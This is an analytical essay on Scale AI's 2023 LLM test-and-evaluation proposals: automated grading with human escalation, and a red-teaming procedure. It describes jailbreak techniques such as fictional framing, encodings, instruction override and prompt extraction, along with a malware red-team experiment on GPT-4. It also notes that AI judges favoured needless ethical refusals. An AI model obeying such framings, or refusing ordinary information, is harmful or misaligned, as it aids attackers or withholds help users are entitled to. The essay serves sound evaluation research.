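# Scale AI's 2023 Approach to Testing and Evaluating Large Language Models

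## What Scale published in 2023 and the testing regime it proposed

Scale AI is a San Francisco company that supplies AI developers with training data and with people to judge their models' output. In 2023 it published two linked documents about testing large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text and write a reply to a user's question or instruction, called the prompt. *Test and Evaluation Vision*, published in August, covers what developers should test, when they should test it and which institutions should take part. *A Holistic Approach for Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a technical report by Slack, Wang and colleagues, followed in the autumn. It sets out a way to divide the grading and attacking of models between software and people, and reports experiments on that approach.

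Scale uses "test and evaluation" (T&E), an old phrase in industries such as aviation, for three activities. Model evaluation measures how well a model does its work. Model monitoring tracks a released model in daily use. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful or unwanted output, so that its developer can record the weakness and fix it. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) compares evaluation to running a programmer's existing tests on ordinary software, and red teaming to finding new bugs and writing new tests for them.

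### Two documents and a product

Scale was founded in 2016. Its early business was labeling data for self-driving-car programs at companies like General Motors and Toyota, and by 2023 it also worked with the US Army and the Defense Department's AI office. Brennan (2023), who ran its public-sector business, told a House subcommittee that September that Scale fine-tuned, red teamed or evaluated nearly all of the leading models. Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples to make a general model better at a particular task. When it announced its testing product, Scale AI described itself as the data partner of companies like OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic.

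The Vision closes with the launch of "Scale LLM Test & Evaluation", a platform then open only to selected customers. Scale AI's blog index, *Company Updates & Technology Articles*, dates the announcement to August 11, 2023. OpenAI was already using the platform for red teaming. McKay, in *Scale Announces Test & Evaluation Platform for LLMs*, listed continuous evaluations, penetration testing, bias evaluations and certifications among its components. The Vision is therefore both a policy proposal and a sales document, because Scale proposed a regime with a large role for outside testers while selling outside testing. The parts of the proposal that match the product, especially certification, deserve the closest scrutiny, though the overlap is no reason to reject the argument.

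The technical report is dated October 5, 2023 in the paper list of Scale Labs, the company's research site. That date is consistent with two statements to Congress. On September 20 Brennan said that Scale would publish its methodology soon, and on October 18 Scale's managing director, a former White House chief technology officer, told another House hearing that it had recently been published (Kratsios (2023), in *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*).

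### What counts as a good answer

Scale's starting point in the Vision is that language is hard to score. Automated measures help, but the company holds that the best overall judgment of quality still comes from human experts, especially people who write well and know the subject. It gives those judges five "axes" to assess:

- Instruction following: whether the model understands what the user is asking of it.
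- Creativity: the creative quality of the answer, a subjective matter, within the limits of the prompt and the model's design.
- Responsibility: how well the model keeps to its design constraints, for instance on bias and toxic language.
- Reasoning: whether its analysis is logically sound.
- Factuality: whether its statements are true or are hallucinations, the field's word for fluent inventions.

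Scale AI then groups evaluations under two headings, "helpfulness" for capability and "harmlessness" for safety, without stating which axes belong under each. McKay himself assigned instruction following, creativity and reasoning to helpfulness, and responsibility and factuality to harmlessness. Scale's later *Test & Evaluation*, a short summary of the technical report for general readers, defines capability as the ability to follow instructions "responsibly and factually", which puts both of McKay's safety axes under capability. Slack and colleagues place factuality under both capability and safety. They make it a criterion for answering open questions, which they class as a capability, and list misleading a user with a hallucination as a safety risk.

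The confusion is understandable because a wrong drug dose is both unhelpful and dangerous. But evaluators who report separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness first need to decide whether a false statement counts toward one score or both. Otherwise, the same statement may count twice in one evaluation and once in the next.

The two headings matter because Scale believes there is a trade-off between them. Its evidence is Meta's work on Llama 2. Meta trained two separate reward models (programs that score answers so that the main model can learn from the scores), one for helpfulness and one for safety, and they sometimes gave the same answer conflicting scores. This is rather thin support for a general trade-off, because it does not show that a developer who improves a model on one measure must make it worse on the other. Scale's conclusion is more modest and easier to accept. The right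 balance depends on who will use the model and for what, so a homework chatbot for children and a model for military planning should balance the two differently. It follows that nobody can judge a model's quality without knowing its intended use and how much risk that use can bear, and much of Scale's policy argument depends on this claim.

### One release, followed through the three processes

Scale describes evaluation, monitoring and red teaming as continual work that intensifies before each major release. To see how the three connect, suppose a developer is preparing a new version of a model, which a school-software company will offer to twelve-year-olds as a homework helper.

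Model evaluation begins while engineers are still changing the model. They run a fixed set of prompts on each candidate version and compare its answers with those of the old version. This is regression testing, and it catches things that the model used to do well and now does badly. If a candidate improves at algebra but gets worse at explaining fractions, the engineers will notice the decline only if the set includes fraction questions. Experts therefore also carry out an exploratory evaluation at major checkpoints (saved stages of a model's development). They use embedding maps, which place prompts of similar meaning close together, to find the areas where the model is weak, and they produce a report card with written comments.

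Targeted red teaming belongs to the same stage. One of the experts might find that the model refuses to explain how to make a firework but gives the recipe when the request is framed as a scene in a play about a chemist. The developer catalogs the attack, adds it to a set of adversarial tests for later versions, and trains the model further until it refuses. The red teamers then try new attacks, because Scale AI wants them to adapt to the model's responses. It quotes OpenAI's account of testing GPT-4 in repeated rounds as new safeguards were added. Scale also wants red teamers to be exceptionally trustworthy, since they often handle unreleased models that have not yet had safety training. The two headings can conflict here, because a model that now refuses the chemist's scene may also refuse an honest question about why magnesium burns. The regression prompts should catch that if they include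 chemistry questions.

Certification is the last step before release. The developer runs a set of standard tests, and the model must meet a preset minimum on an academic benchmark (a standard set of test questions), an industry-specific test or a regulator's standard. The developer learns less about any one weakness from certification than from the experts' exploration, but gets an overall result across categories such as bias, toxicity, or legal and medical advice. For the homework helper, the school company might care most about bias and toxicity.

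Once children are using the product, software reviews every answer or a rolling sample and passes anomalous ones to a human expert. For example, if a pupil asks about the causes of a war and the model invents a treaty, the software flags the answer, a historian confirms the error, and the example goes into the test set for regression testing the next version.

The weak point of this loop is that the historian sees only the answers the software flags as anomalous, so an invented treaty it fails to flag goes out to the next pupil too. Having people check a random sample of unflagged answers would help, but the Vision does not propose this. Slack and colleagues did later have red teamers review a sample of automated verdicts. Scale also did not specify a sample size for monitoring, a pass mark for certification, or who could stop a release when a model failed.

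### When to trust an automated judgment

In its summary of the report, Scale AI stated three principles. Developers should test both what a model can do and how safe it remains under stress. They should automate testing where they safely can, using a quantitative estimate of confidence to decide when to trust an automated judgment. They should also match the rigor of testing to the risk of the intended use, so medical AI regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) needs more rigorous testing than AI that writes poetry.

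The second principle is the most specific, and the technical report turns it into a procedure in which a language model votes several times on each comparison and people take over when the votes split too far. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) describes a similar triage system for medicine, in which several independent AI checks clear low-risk outputs and send ambiguous or high-risk cases to clinicians. Scale's principle brings in people only when the automated grader is uncertain. If the grader's votes all agreed on a wrong drug dose, no human would review the case, however much harm the dose could do. Scale stated its second and third principles separately, but it could have closed this gap by combining them and requiring more confidence, or no automation at all, where the stakes are high.

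Scale's officials illustrated the third principle with pairs of uses that are easy to rank. Brennan contrasted cancer research with routine summaries, and Kratsios contrasted medical diagnostics with film recommendations. The principle is harder to apply to a general chatbot that writes a poem for one user and answers a question about chest pain for the next, because its developer has no single intended use to match the testing to.

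### Who does the testing

Scale AI divides testing and evaluation among four groups. Developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, test their own models as described above. Enterprises that build products on those models monitor them in production, and an enterprise that fine-tunes an open model also takes on many of the developer's tasks, including expert red teaming. The government writes the rules and also needs tests for the models its roughly three million federal employees adopt. The Defense Department, for example, has to worry about leaks of classified information. The fourth group, in which Scale includes itself, is third parties: universities, nonprofits, think tanks and companies that sell testing.

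Scale also proposed a red-teaming network, run by a third party, that developers could choose to join. The network would red team all its members' models, collect findings from their internal teams and, where possible, the public, and alert every member to new vulnerabilities. Scale reasoned that an attack on one model can work on others, citing research in which the same adversarial text worked against models from different companies. The network would pay its expert red teamers according to the value of what they found, much as software firms pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who report flaws.

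The case for sharing is good, but Scale offered no answer to three difficulties with the terms. Whoever runs the network holds a collection of working attacks on every member's product. Developers with embarrassing weaknesses have the least reason to opt in. Paying for attacks by value requires someone to decide whether an attack is new or an old one reworded, which is harder to judge for prompts than for most software bugs.

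Certification is the other large task for third parties. Regulators would enforce performance standards for each industry and use, and an outside organization would periodically check whether enterprises meet them and award or renew an official certificate. Scale modeled this on existing information security certification.

### Regulating uses or regulating models

Scale wanted those standards to come from existing federal agencies. It argued that because acceptable risk depends on the use, a legislature would find it extremely difficult to write one set of detailed standards for all AI, while agencies already know their own fields. Brennan also proposed a central body to coordinate matters that cut across agencies, such as research priorities. Kratsios argued that testing before sale is normal in nearly every industry, and that the FDA is better placed than a new AI regulator to decide how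 accurate a diagnostic tool must be. He also urged Congress to make sure existing law was carried out before adding to it, and cited a Stanford finding that the government had implemented less than 40 percent of 45 legal requirements on AI.

That last figure can also be used against Scale's plan, which would give agencies many more duties, one use at a time. If agencies have been slow to carry out the duties they already have, Scale needed to explain why they would now be quicker, and it did not.

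A deeper objection is that some dangers don't belong to any sector. The risks Slack and colleagues list include help with bioweapons and cyberattacks, and harms, up to existential risk, from models whose behavior departs from human aims. No agency licenses the use of a general chatbot for help with a pathogen. Scale recognized such dangers. The Vision asks red teamers to look for nuclear and biological risks, and Kratsios suggested that the Department of Energy host the government's work on assessing "frontier risk". Since that work assesses models, Scale's own witness thus accepted that some government testing has to start from the model, though he did not propose legal duties for its developer.

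Regulation by use may also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks of losing control of a model may arise while its developer is using it internally, often long before release. At that point the model has no customer or sector, so regulation by use has nothing to apply to. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it has an interest in early access, but its argument about timing doesn't depend on that interest.

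Within three months of the Vision, federal policy had moved toward the model it proposed. According to CSET's *Why Evaluate Large Language Models?*, President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 required companies to report evaluation results. Christina Knight told Lawfare that the order combined industry-specific regulation with government research on foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build products. She favored the research because many independent scholars lack the computing power for serious safety work. This is a reasonable middle position, but research alone does not require developers to do anything.

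Regulation by use works well for the homework helper, because a school authority or consumer agency can set requirements for the product. For dangers that don't belong to a particular sector, Scale's regime relies on developers to test voluntarily. Whether the regime seems adequate depends on whether one trusts developers to run tests that might delay a release.

### Audits and embedded evaluators in 2026

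California, New York and Illinois have since imposed legal duties on AI developers. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that all three states' laws focus on frontier models and the gravest harms, such as help with weapons of mass destruction. Illinois became the first state to require independent safety audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on July 6, 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports. The audit requirement starts on January 1, 2028 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

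Illinois has enacted a third-party check, but not the kind Scale proposed. The Illinois auditor examines whether a developer complies with the act. According to the summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, compliance includes publishing a framework for assessing catastrophic risk and covering the internal use of models. Scale's certifier would examine whether a model performs well enough for a particular industry. The two checks would complement each other, because a developer could comply with the act while its model was unfit for hospitals, or neglect the safety framework while its model was certified for every industry.

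Neither works without competent auditors. MultiState estimates that there is roughly a year and a half before 2028 to build up the expertise. NAAIMES (2026), an international network, has published a best-practice document that guides third-party evaluators through their work step by step, starting with how to choose evaluations.

Two of Scale's 2023 customers have since let outsiders into their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable models, was getting access close to that of Anthropic's own staff. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). To keep its evaluators independent, Anthropic requires, among other conditions, that they hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Scale set no such condition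 in 2023, when its concern was whether a developer could trust the testers with secrets.

Secrecy has limited what the public learns from such access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions about risk openly, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers can therefore see how much they are taking on trust, which is better than a bare certificate, but they cannot check the reasoning themselves.

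OpenAI followed on November 16 with a pilot for four organizations, listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the program much more restrictive than that. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company looking at training, evaluations and internal use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out an agreement that lets them publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations. These teams will see far more of a developer's work than Scale's certifiers would have needed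 to, but only for a fixed term, whereas Scale had asked for continuous testing.

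## How the technical report divides grading between models and people

Slack and colleagues tested Scale's rule for automation on open-ended prompts, which have no answer key. Their framework also includes fixed benchmarks and live conversations with a model, but they did not include those in the grading experiments.

### Ten categories of task

To choose its prompts, Scale AI sorted what people ask of language models into ten categories and named the main criteria for a good answer in each. Four categories deal mostly with text: classification, information retrieval (answering from a supplied document), rewriting, and generation of new material. The criteria for open question answering are factuality and knowledge of the subject. Reasoning, math and coding require a correct result, and coding is also judged on the quality of the code. The criteria for conversation are tone and engagement.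 The last category, "illogical", covers harmless nonsense, such as asking how the sun sets if the earth is flat, and a good answer identifies the problem.

Existing task lists had too few tasks built around long reference texts, a type Scale often saw from business customers. Their categories were also too broad. "Generation", for example, can mean writing a rap song or planning a ten-day road trip, so Slack and colleagues added subcategories.

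Scale AI built the evaluation prompts from this list but reported no results by category. The experiments therefore don't show whether GPT-4 grades math reliably and poems badly, which a developer would need to know before automating the grading of math and leaving poems to people.

### Ten votes on each pair

The grader, either GPT-4 or Claude 2.0, reads a prompt and two answers, writes a short rationale and names the answer that people would prefer. The wording of the request comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which also describes scoring each answer on its own. Single scores can miss small differences, but pairwise comparison requires much more grading as the number of models grows. With ten models, each prompt needs 45 comparisons instead of ten scores. Slack and colleagues said they would compare the two methods, but they report results only for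 pairwise comparison.

A single verdict on a pair is unreliable because graders have position bias, a tendency to choose an answer for its place in the prompt. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 80 pairs of answers from ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model, in both orders. The two verdicts conflicted on 37 of the 80 pairs. When the weaker Alpaca-13B replaced ChatGPT, they conflicted on only four, so order matters most when the answers are close in quality. The problem has persisted since GPT-4. *DIAL* (2026), which presents a method for correcting it, notes that sensitivity to order varies with the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison.

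Scale's procedure asks the grader the same question ten times, five times with each answer first. It sets the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to 1.0, so that repeated requests can produce different votes. The next step is to calculate the entropy of the votes, a standard measure of how evenly they are spread:

W = −Σ r log r

Here r is the share of votes for each outcome, whether the first answer, the second, or neither. The majority verdict stands unless W is above a threshold C, in which case the pair goes to human annotators. Slack and colleagues recommend C = 0.3 but don't give the base of the logarithm, so the table shows both likely bases.

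| Vote split | W, natural logarithm | W, base 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 8 to 2 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 7 to 3 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| 5 to 5 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

The method guards against position bias by requiring a verdict to hold when the order of the answers changes. A grader that always chose the first answer would split its votes five to five, and the pair would go to people. With C = 0.3, the recommended rule accepts GPT-4's verdict only when all ten votes agree, because a single dissenting vote puts W above the threshold in either base.

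The formula makes the rule look more finely graded than it is. The rule's strictness also depends on the number of votes, since a 19 to 1 split would pass if there were twenty. Which pairs pass depends partly on chance. A grader that chose the same answer nine times out of ten, whatever the order, would produce ten matching votes only about 35 percent of the time, so a second run could send people many of the pairs that passed the first.

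Wang and colleagues had tried a similar method a few months earlier. They collected three scores from GPT-4 for each order of the two responses, calculated the entropy of the resulting wins, ties and losses, and gave the most uncertain 20 percent of pairs to people. Agreement with the majority of three annotators rose from 62.5 to 73.8 percent. Slack and colleagues used far more data but don't cite this work.

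### What the threshold saved

Scale's first dataset had 500 prompts, written by experts on its platform, with answers from Llama 2 70B and Falcon 7B. It compared a large model with a small one, since Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and Falcon 7B has 7 billion. The second dataset had 900 prompts, each with an answer from GPT-4 and a human expert's rewrite of that answer. People produce better text by rewriting than by starting from nothing, so these pairs were harder to tell apart. The consensus of three independent annotators served as the correct verdict. The results also include pairs in which both answers came from Llama 2 70B, which the description of the data doesn't mention.

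On the harder set, GPT-4 agreed with the annotators on about 78 percent of the roughly 300 pairs below the threshold, compared with about 65 percent of all pairs. GPT-4 was therefore more accurate when its votes were unanimous, though it was wrong on more than one in five of those pairs. It agreed with the annotators on nearly all the comparisons of Llama and Falcon.

Slack and colleagues then had GPT-4 grade the high-confidence pairs and people grade the rest. On the GPT-4 and rewrite pairs, they reported about 90 percent agreement with human judgment using about 65 percent of the annotation time. For Llama against Falcon, they reported close to 100 percent agreement using 10 percent of the time.

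The 90 percent figure sounds better than it is. People labeled about two thirds of the harder pairs, and the experiment counted all of those labels as correct, because it compared the annotators' consensus with itself. The expected result is then

1/3 × 0.78 + 2/3 × 1 ≈ 0.93,

which is close to the reported figure. Most of the 90 percent comes from the human share. If GPT-4 had graded a random third of the pairs at its average accuracy of 65 percent, the same sum would give about 88 percent. Choosing the pairs by entropy thus gained between two and five percentage points, depending on whether one starts from the reported figure or the calculated one.

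Real annotators also make mistakes. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, individual annotators agreed with their group's majority verdict only 72 percent of the time on average. A company that paid for one opinion per pair instead of three could not assume its human labels were right, and its combined accuracy might fall well below 90 percent.

The technical report's introduction gives different figures again, claiming 86 percent accuracy with up to 20 percent of the work handed to AI. Neither number appears in the results section. The 86 percent may be GPT-4's accuracy on the automated pairs alone. It can't be a combined figure of the kind just described, because if people labeled 80 percent of the pairs and all their labels counted as correct, GPT-4 would have been right on only 30 percent of the rest, which is worse than guessing.

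The conclusion attributes the 90 percent agreement for 65 percent of the time to the comparison of Llama with itself, while the results section attributes it to GPT-4 and the human rewrites. The results section is probably right, since automating 300 of the 900 pairs leaves about two thirds for people. Anyone quoting a headline number from the report should first check which experiment produced it.

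### Can one threshold serve every comparison?

The same threshold of 0.3 gave 78 percent agreement on one dataset and nearly 100 percent on another, so it doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy. A developer who uses it on a new set of prompts won't know how often the accepted verdicts are wrong.

Later researchers solved much of this problem by using human labels to set the threshold. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) set a target of 90 percent agreement with people on comparisons of summaries. When they relied on GPT-4-turbo's confidence without calibrating it, they reached the target in only 42 percent of 1,000 trials. They then used 500 human-labeled pairs to calibrate the thresholds for a chain of three models, in which a cheap model grades first and passes doubtful pairs to a stronger one. The calibrated chain reached the target in 91 percent of trials and graded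 56 percent of the pairs without human help.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes the modern method most similar to Scale's. It averages the probabilities that a model gives to each answer when the answers are shown in both orders, then calculates the entropy of the average. It uses labeled examples to find the highest entropy threshold that keeps the expected error rate among accepted verdicts under a chosen limit. On a set of chat questions with a 10 percent limit, uncalibrated confidence thresholds produced error rates of 18 to 25 percent. Calibrated thresholds kept the error rate just under 10 percent, but accepted only 25 to 54 percent of verdicts, depending on the model.

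Scale's method could not have met this standard on its own difficult dataset. The verdicts it accepted there were wrong about 22 percent of the time, and with ten votes no rule is stricter than unanimity. A developer who wanted an error rate of 10 percent would have needed more votes, a better grader or more people. Scale's method has the practical advantage of needing only the grader's votes, while Badshah and colleagues need the grader's internal probabilities, which companies don't always provide. Their guarantee also assumes that future pairs resemble the labeled ones, so a developer has to calibrate again when its prompts change.

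Asking the grader how sure it is would take less compute than ten votes. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that on 490 pairs, the probabilities a model stated were off by 12 points on average, compared with 27 for the probabilities read from its output. Badshah and colleagues, however, found stated confidence almost useless for telling right verdicts from wrong ones. These findings are compatible, because a grader that states 75 percent confidence every time and is right 75 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in deciding which pairs to send to a person. A measure of disagreement such as Scale's is better for that purpose.

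Even a good confidence measure can fail outside pairwise tests. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* that a model choosing among many answers spreads its probability over all of them, so higher confidence may no longer mean less disagreement with people.

### Did GPT-4 favor its own answers?

Because GPT-4 had written one answer in each of the 900 harder pairs, it was grading its own work. Slack and colleagues concluded that it had "considerable bias" toward its own answers. Their evidence is a table that sorts the pairs under the heading "Ground Truth" and counts how often each grader agreed with the annotators:

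| Published row | GPT-4 grader: agreed / pairs | Claude 2.0 grader: agreed / pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 answer | 156 / 290 (54%) | 124 / 250 (50%) |
| Human rewrite | 274 / 360 (76%) | 355 / 510 (70%) |
| Tie | 20 / 250 (8%) | 18 / 140 (13%) |
| Total | 450 / 900 (50%) | 497 / 900 (55%) |

Read literally, the first row covers pairs in which the annotators preferred GPT-4's answer. Separating pairs by which answer people preferred would be a sensible way to look for bias, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also measures a judge's agreement this way. But a grader biased toward its own answers should agree with people most often when they prefer those answers. GPT-4 agreed less often in those cases, so under the literal reading it leaned toward the human rewrites, the opposite of the stated conclusion.

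The literal reading also doesn't explain why the rows contain 290, 360 and 250 pairs for one grader and 250, 510 and 140 for the other, since the annotators' preferences can't depend on which model did the grading. The rows most likely show the graders' own verdicts. If so, GPT-4 chose its own answer 290 times, and the annotators agreed with 54 percent of those choices.

That fits self-bias better, but Claude 2.0 shows almost the same gap between the rows, and neither answer was its own. A simpler explanation is that people preferred the rewrites, so any grader's vote for a rewrite was more likely to match theirs. Suppose that whenever the annotators disagreed with a grader's choice, they preferred the other answer. Both halves of the table then imply that people preferred the rewrite in about 63 percent of the pairs the grader decided. GPT-4 would have agreed with them on 64 percent of the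 pairs where they preferred its answer and 67 percent of those where they preferred the rewrite, so its errors would be almost even. The calculation is approximate because it ignores pairs the annotators called ties, but it shows little sign of a considerable bias.

Excluding ties, GPT-4 chose its own answers in 45 percent of pairs, while Claude 2.0 chose GPT-4's answers in 33 percent. People chose them in about 37 percent, so part of the difference comes from Claude 2.0 choosing them less often than people did. The claim that GPT-4 was the considerably more accurate grader is also doubtful. It did better in both main rows, but it gave so many ties that Claude 2.0 agreed with the annotators more often overall.

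Later work suggests that self-preference is smaller and less uniform than researchers first thought. *UDA* (2025) reports that some models overrated their own answers and others underrated them, with a range from −38 to +90 percent on one benchmark. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, asked how much of the effect was poor judgment on hard questions. They took cases in which a judge's own answer was the worse one and replaced it with another model's similarly bad answer. The judge often voted for the replacement. Over 37,448 pairs, only 10.4 percent of the measured self-preference went beyond this baseline.

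Some models, including several in the Qwen2.5 family, still favored their own outputs after the correction. When GPT-4 judged news summaries, it was less likely to vote for an inferior summary if the summary was its own. This is another reason to doubt that GPT-4 generally favors its own outputs, though it doesn't settle what happened with Scale's prompts.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model picked sets of 20 story elements from a shared list, so writing style couldn't reveal who had made a selection. When the judges weren't told who had made a selection, their preference for their own work disappeared once the researchers controlled for quality and harshness and left out two judges that barely varied their scores. But labeling a selection "your own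 selection" rather than "another language model" raised its score by roughly 0.3 to 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, even when the label was false. Developers can easily remove that influence by hiding who wrote each answer.

Scale's entropy method can't remove self-preference where it exists. Slack and colleagues list self-bias among the problems their confidence estimates should reduce, but a grader that favors its own answer regardless of the order in which the two are shown can vote for it every time, and the pair then never reaches a person. Roytburg and colleagues found that a judge's entropy on hard questions was about the same whether or not one of the answers was its own, so a stricter threshold would not single out these cases either. The practical solution is to use a grader that did not write any of the answers.

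### Confident mistakes

Slack and colleagues also used the Llama and Falcon pairs to examine cases where GPT-4 had low entropy and was wrong. (They give the threshold there as 3.0, apparently a slip for 0.3, since W can't reach 3.0 with three possible outcomes.) In the largest group, Llama had refused on ethical grounds and Falcon had tried to answer. One of the prompts asked for the signs and symptoms of starvation. GPT-4 tended to prefer the refusal, while the annotators strongly preferred the attempt.

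This finding has held up well. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) found that language-model judges rated ethical refusals significantly more favorably than human users did. The judges showed no such difference on technical refusals, such as a model saying it has no live data. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) cites separate work by Pasch on about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two models' answers. In those votes, ethical refusals cut a model's win rate from 36 to 8 percent.

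User votes don't measure safety, since someone who wants malware will also vote against a refusal. In Kireyev's own analysis of chat logs, refusals made users less likely to continue for only about half of the models that allowed a precise estimate. But starvation symptoms are ordinary medical information, and training a model on GPT-4's verdicts would teach it to withhold them. Because all ten votes can reflect the same preference for caution, developers could have people grade every pair that contains a refusal, whatever its entropy.

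The other main group of errors involved recent facts, such as the production budget of the Super Mario movie. GPT-4 often confidently accepted a wrong answer from Llama about events after its training data ended. Newer models have the same weakness when they work without outside sources. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested models on laws that had changed after their training. Without outside sources, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome about 40 percent of the time, even though many of the questions had yes-or-no answers, and its legal reasoning was never correct. The models rarely expressed uncertainty. The experiment tested answering, not grading, but a grader without outside sources has the same outdated information, and repeating the question ten times doesn't update it. To grade answers about recent events reliably, a model needs a search tool or a reference answer.

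## How the technical report organizes red teaming

For safety testing, Slack and colleagues began with a list of risks, the harms a developer wants to prevent, and a separate list of vulnerabilities, the weaknesses in a model that let those harms happen.

### Risks and vulnerabilities

Scale kept the lists apart because one weakness can lead to many harms. A model that drops its safeguards when a request is framed as fiction may do so for malware, fraud and weapons. A tester with a single combined list might record this framing under malware and never try it on fraud. One harm can also arise in more than one way. Private data can leak by accident in ordinary use or be extracted by an attacker, and these need different tests.

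The technical report classifies risks by whether the user wanted the harm and whether it falls on the user or on someone else. The first distinction determines whether testers simulate everyday use or an attack. The second helps them decide how much risk is acceptable.

| Risk area | User's intent | Party harmed | Typical harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful information | Benign | The user | False statements, unqualified medical or legal advice |
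| Harm against groups | Benign | Targeted groups | Bias and discrimination |
| Distribution of sensitive content | Probably malicious | Other individuals | Violations of privacy |
| Enabling malicious actors | Malicious | The public | Help with cyberattacks, fraud or weapons |
| Misalignment | Benign | The public | Harm through other systems, up to existential risk |

The list leaves out effects on employment, because Slack and colleagues wanted risks that a developer could reduce before release. It also leaves out malicious intent combined with harm to the user, which they did not consider meaningful. This second omission looks like a mistake, because a suicidal person who asks a chatbot about methods both wants the harm and suffers it, while the "harmful information" category assumes that the user did not want it. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100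 Generative AI Products*, describe how Microsoft's red team tests for this by playing users in distress, including some who say they intend to harm themselves.

The technical report describes three vulnerabilities. Unreliability means a model produces harmful results in normal use. Susceptibility to adversarial prompts means a user can trick the model into doing what its developer forbids. Misaligned agency means a model with access to tools takes actions that don't match the user's goals.

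Slack and colleagues list nine types of adversarial technique. Some try to override the model's instructions, while others disguise a request with an encoding, an odd writing style, a fictional setting or computer code. The list does not fully separate harm from method, because two of the nine, extracting training data and making the model repeat its hidden instructions, are goals that an attacker could pursue with several of the other techniques. Similarly, the report defines the risk of misalignment by its cause, so that risk largely duplicates the vulnerability called misaligned agency.

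### From scope to report

Scale adapted its procedure from the Penetration Testing Execution Standard, which is for cybersecurity testers who break into a client's systems with permission. The tester and the developer first agree on the scope: why they are testing, how people will use the model and what is out of bounds. Threat modeling then turns the scope into a list of relevant risks and vulnerabilities. Subject experts, such as education specialists for a model used in schools, add examples. If the model can use tools, the list has to include what it might do with them.

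The attacks then take place in three phases, the first of which is automated. Rule-based scanners send stock prompts, and models trained to attack other models write new ones. Other programs search for strings of text that look meaningless to a person but trigger a bad response. Slack and colleagues consider automated methods most useful for checking whether a model withstands variations on known attacks. Successful attacks are then passed to human testers.

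The next group is generalists, whom Scale chooses for their skill at attacking models. They invent new kinds of attack, look for weaknesses specific to the model and review some of the results from automated graders. When an attack works, they decide whether a subject expert needs to see it.

The experts check whether the attacks they receive succeeded and how much harm they could do. For example, an answer about making a dangerous chemical might alarm a generalist, but a chemist would notice if it omitted a critical piece of information. The experts also develop the attacks further and devise their own. Because experts are scarce, Scale wants to reserve their time for this work. The last stage is a report to the developer that describes the tests, ranks the weaknesses by severity and includes sample attacks.

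### The malware experiment

Slack and colleagues tried the three attack phases on GPT-4, looking only at one risk, malware, and one vulnerability, adversarial prompts. Five risks and three vulnerabilities make fifteen possible combinations, though not all are plausible, and the experiment covered part of one.

The automated phase used Garak, an open-source scanner. Its malware probe generated 240 prompts, and the researchers sampled ten GPT-4 responses to each. They counted an attack as successful if the response contained code.

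The 14 generalists had red-teamed models before, but had not specialized in malware. Each held open-ended conversations of up to five turns. At every turn they saw two responses from GPT-4, ranked them by harmfulness and continued from the worse one. Afterward they rated how severe the harm was and scored their own success from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as a success.

The 27 experts had experience in information security and computer science. The "unseeded" group received the same task as the generalists. The "seeded" group received a successful attack from Garak or a generalist as an example for some tasks, and no example for others.

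Generalists reported success in 80 percent of their conversations, compared with 46 percent for the unseeded experts. The seeded experts reported a 52 percent success rate on the tasks without examples, and did better than the unseeded group overall. Garak had the lowest success rate. But both groups of experts rated their successful attacks as more severe than the generalists rated theirs, and often obtained more sophisticated code.

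### Can these success rates be compared?

The gap between software and people is the hardest to interpret, because the two rates count different things. Garak's rate counts single responses. The human rate counts whole conversations, in which a tester could see up to ten responses. If each response had an independent 15 percent chance of being harmful, ten of them would include at least one harmful response about 80 percent of the time:

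1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80

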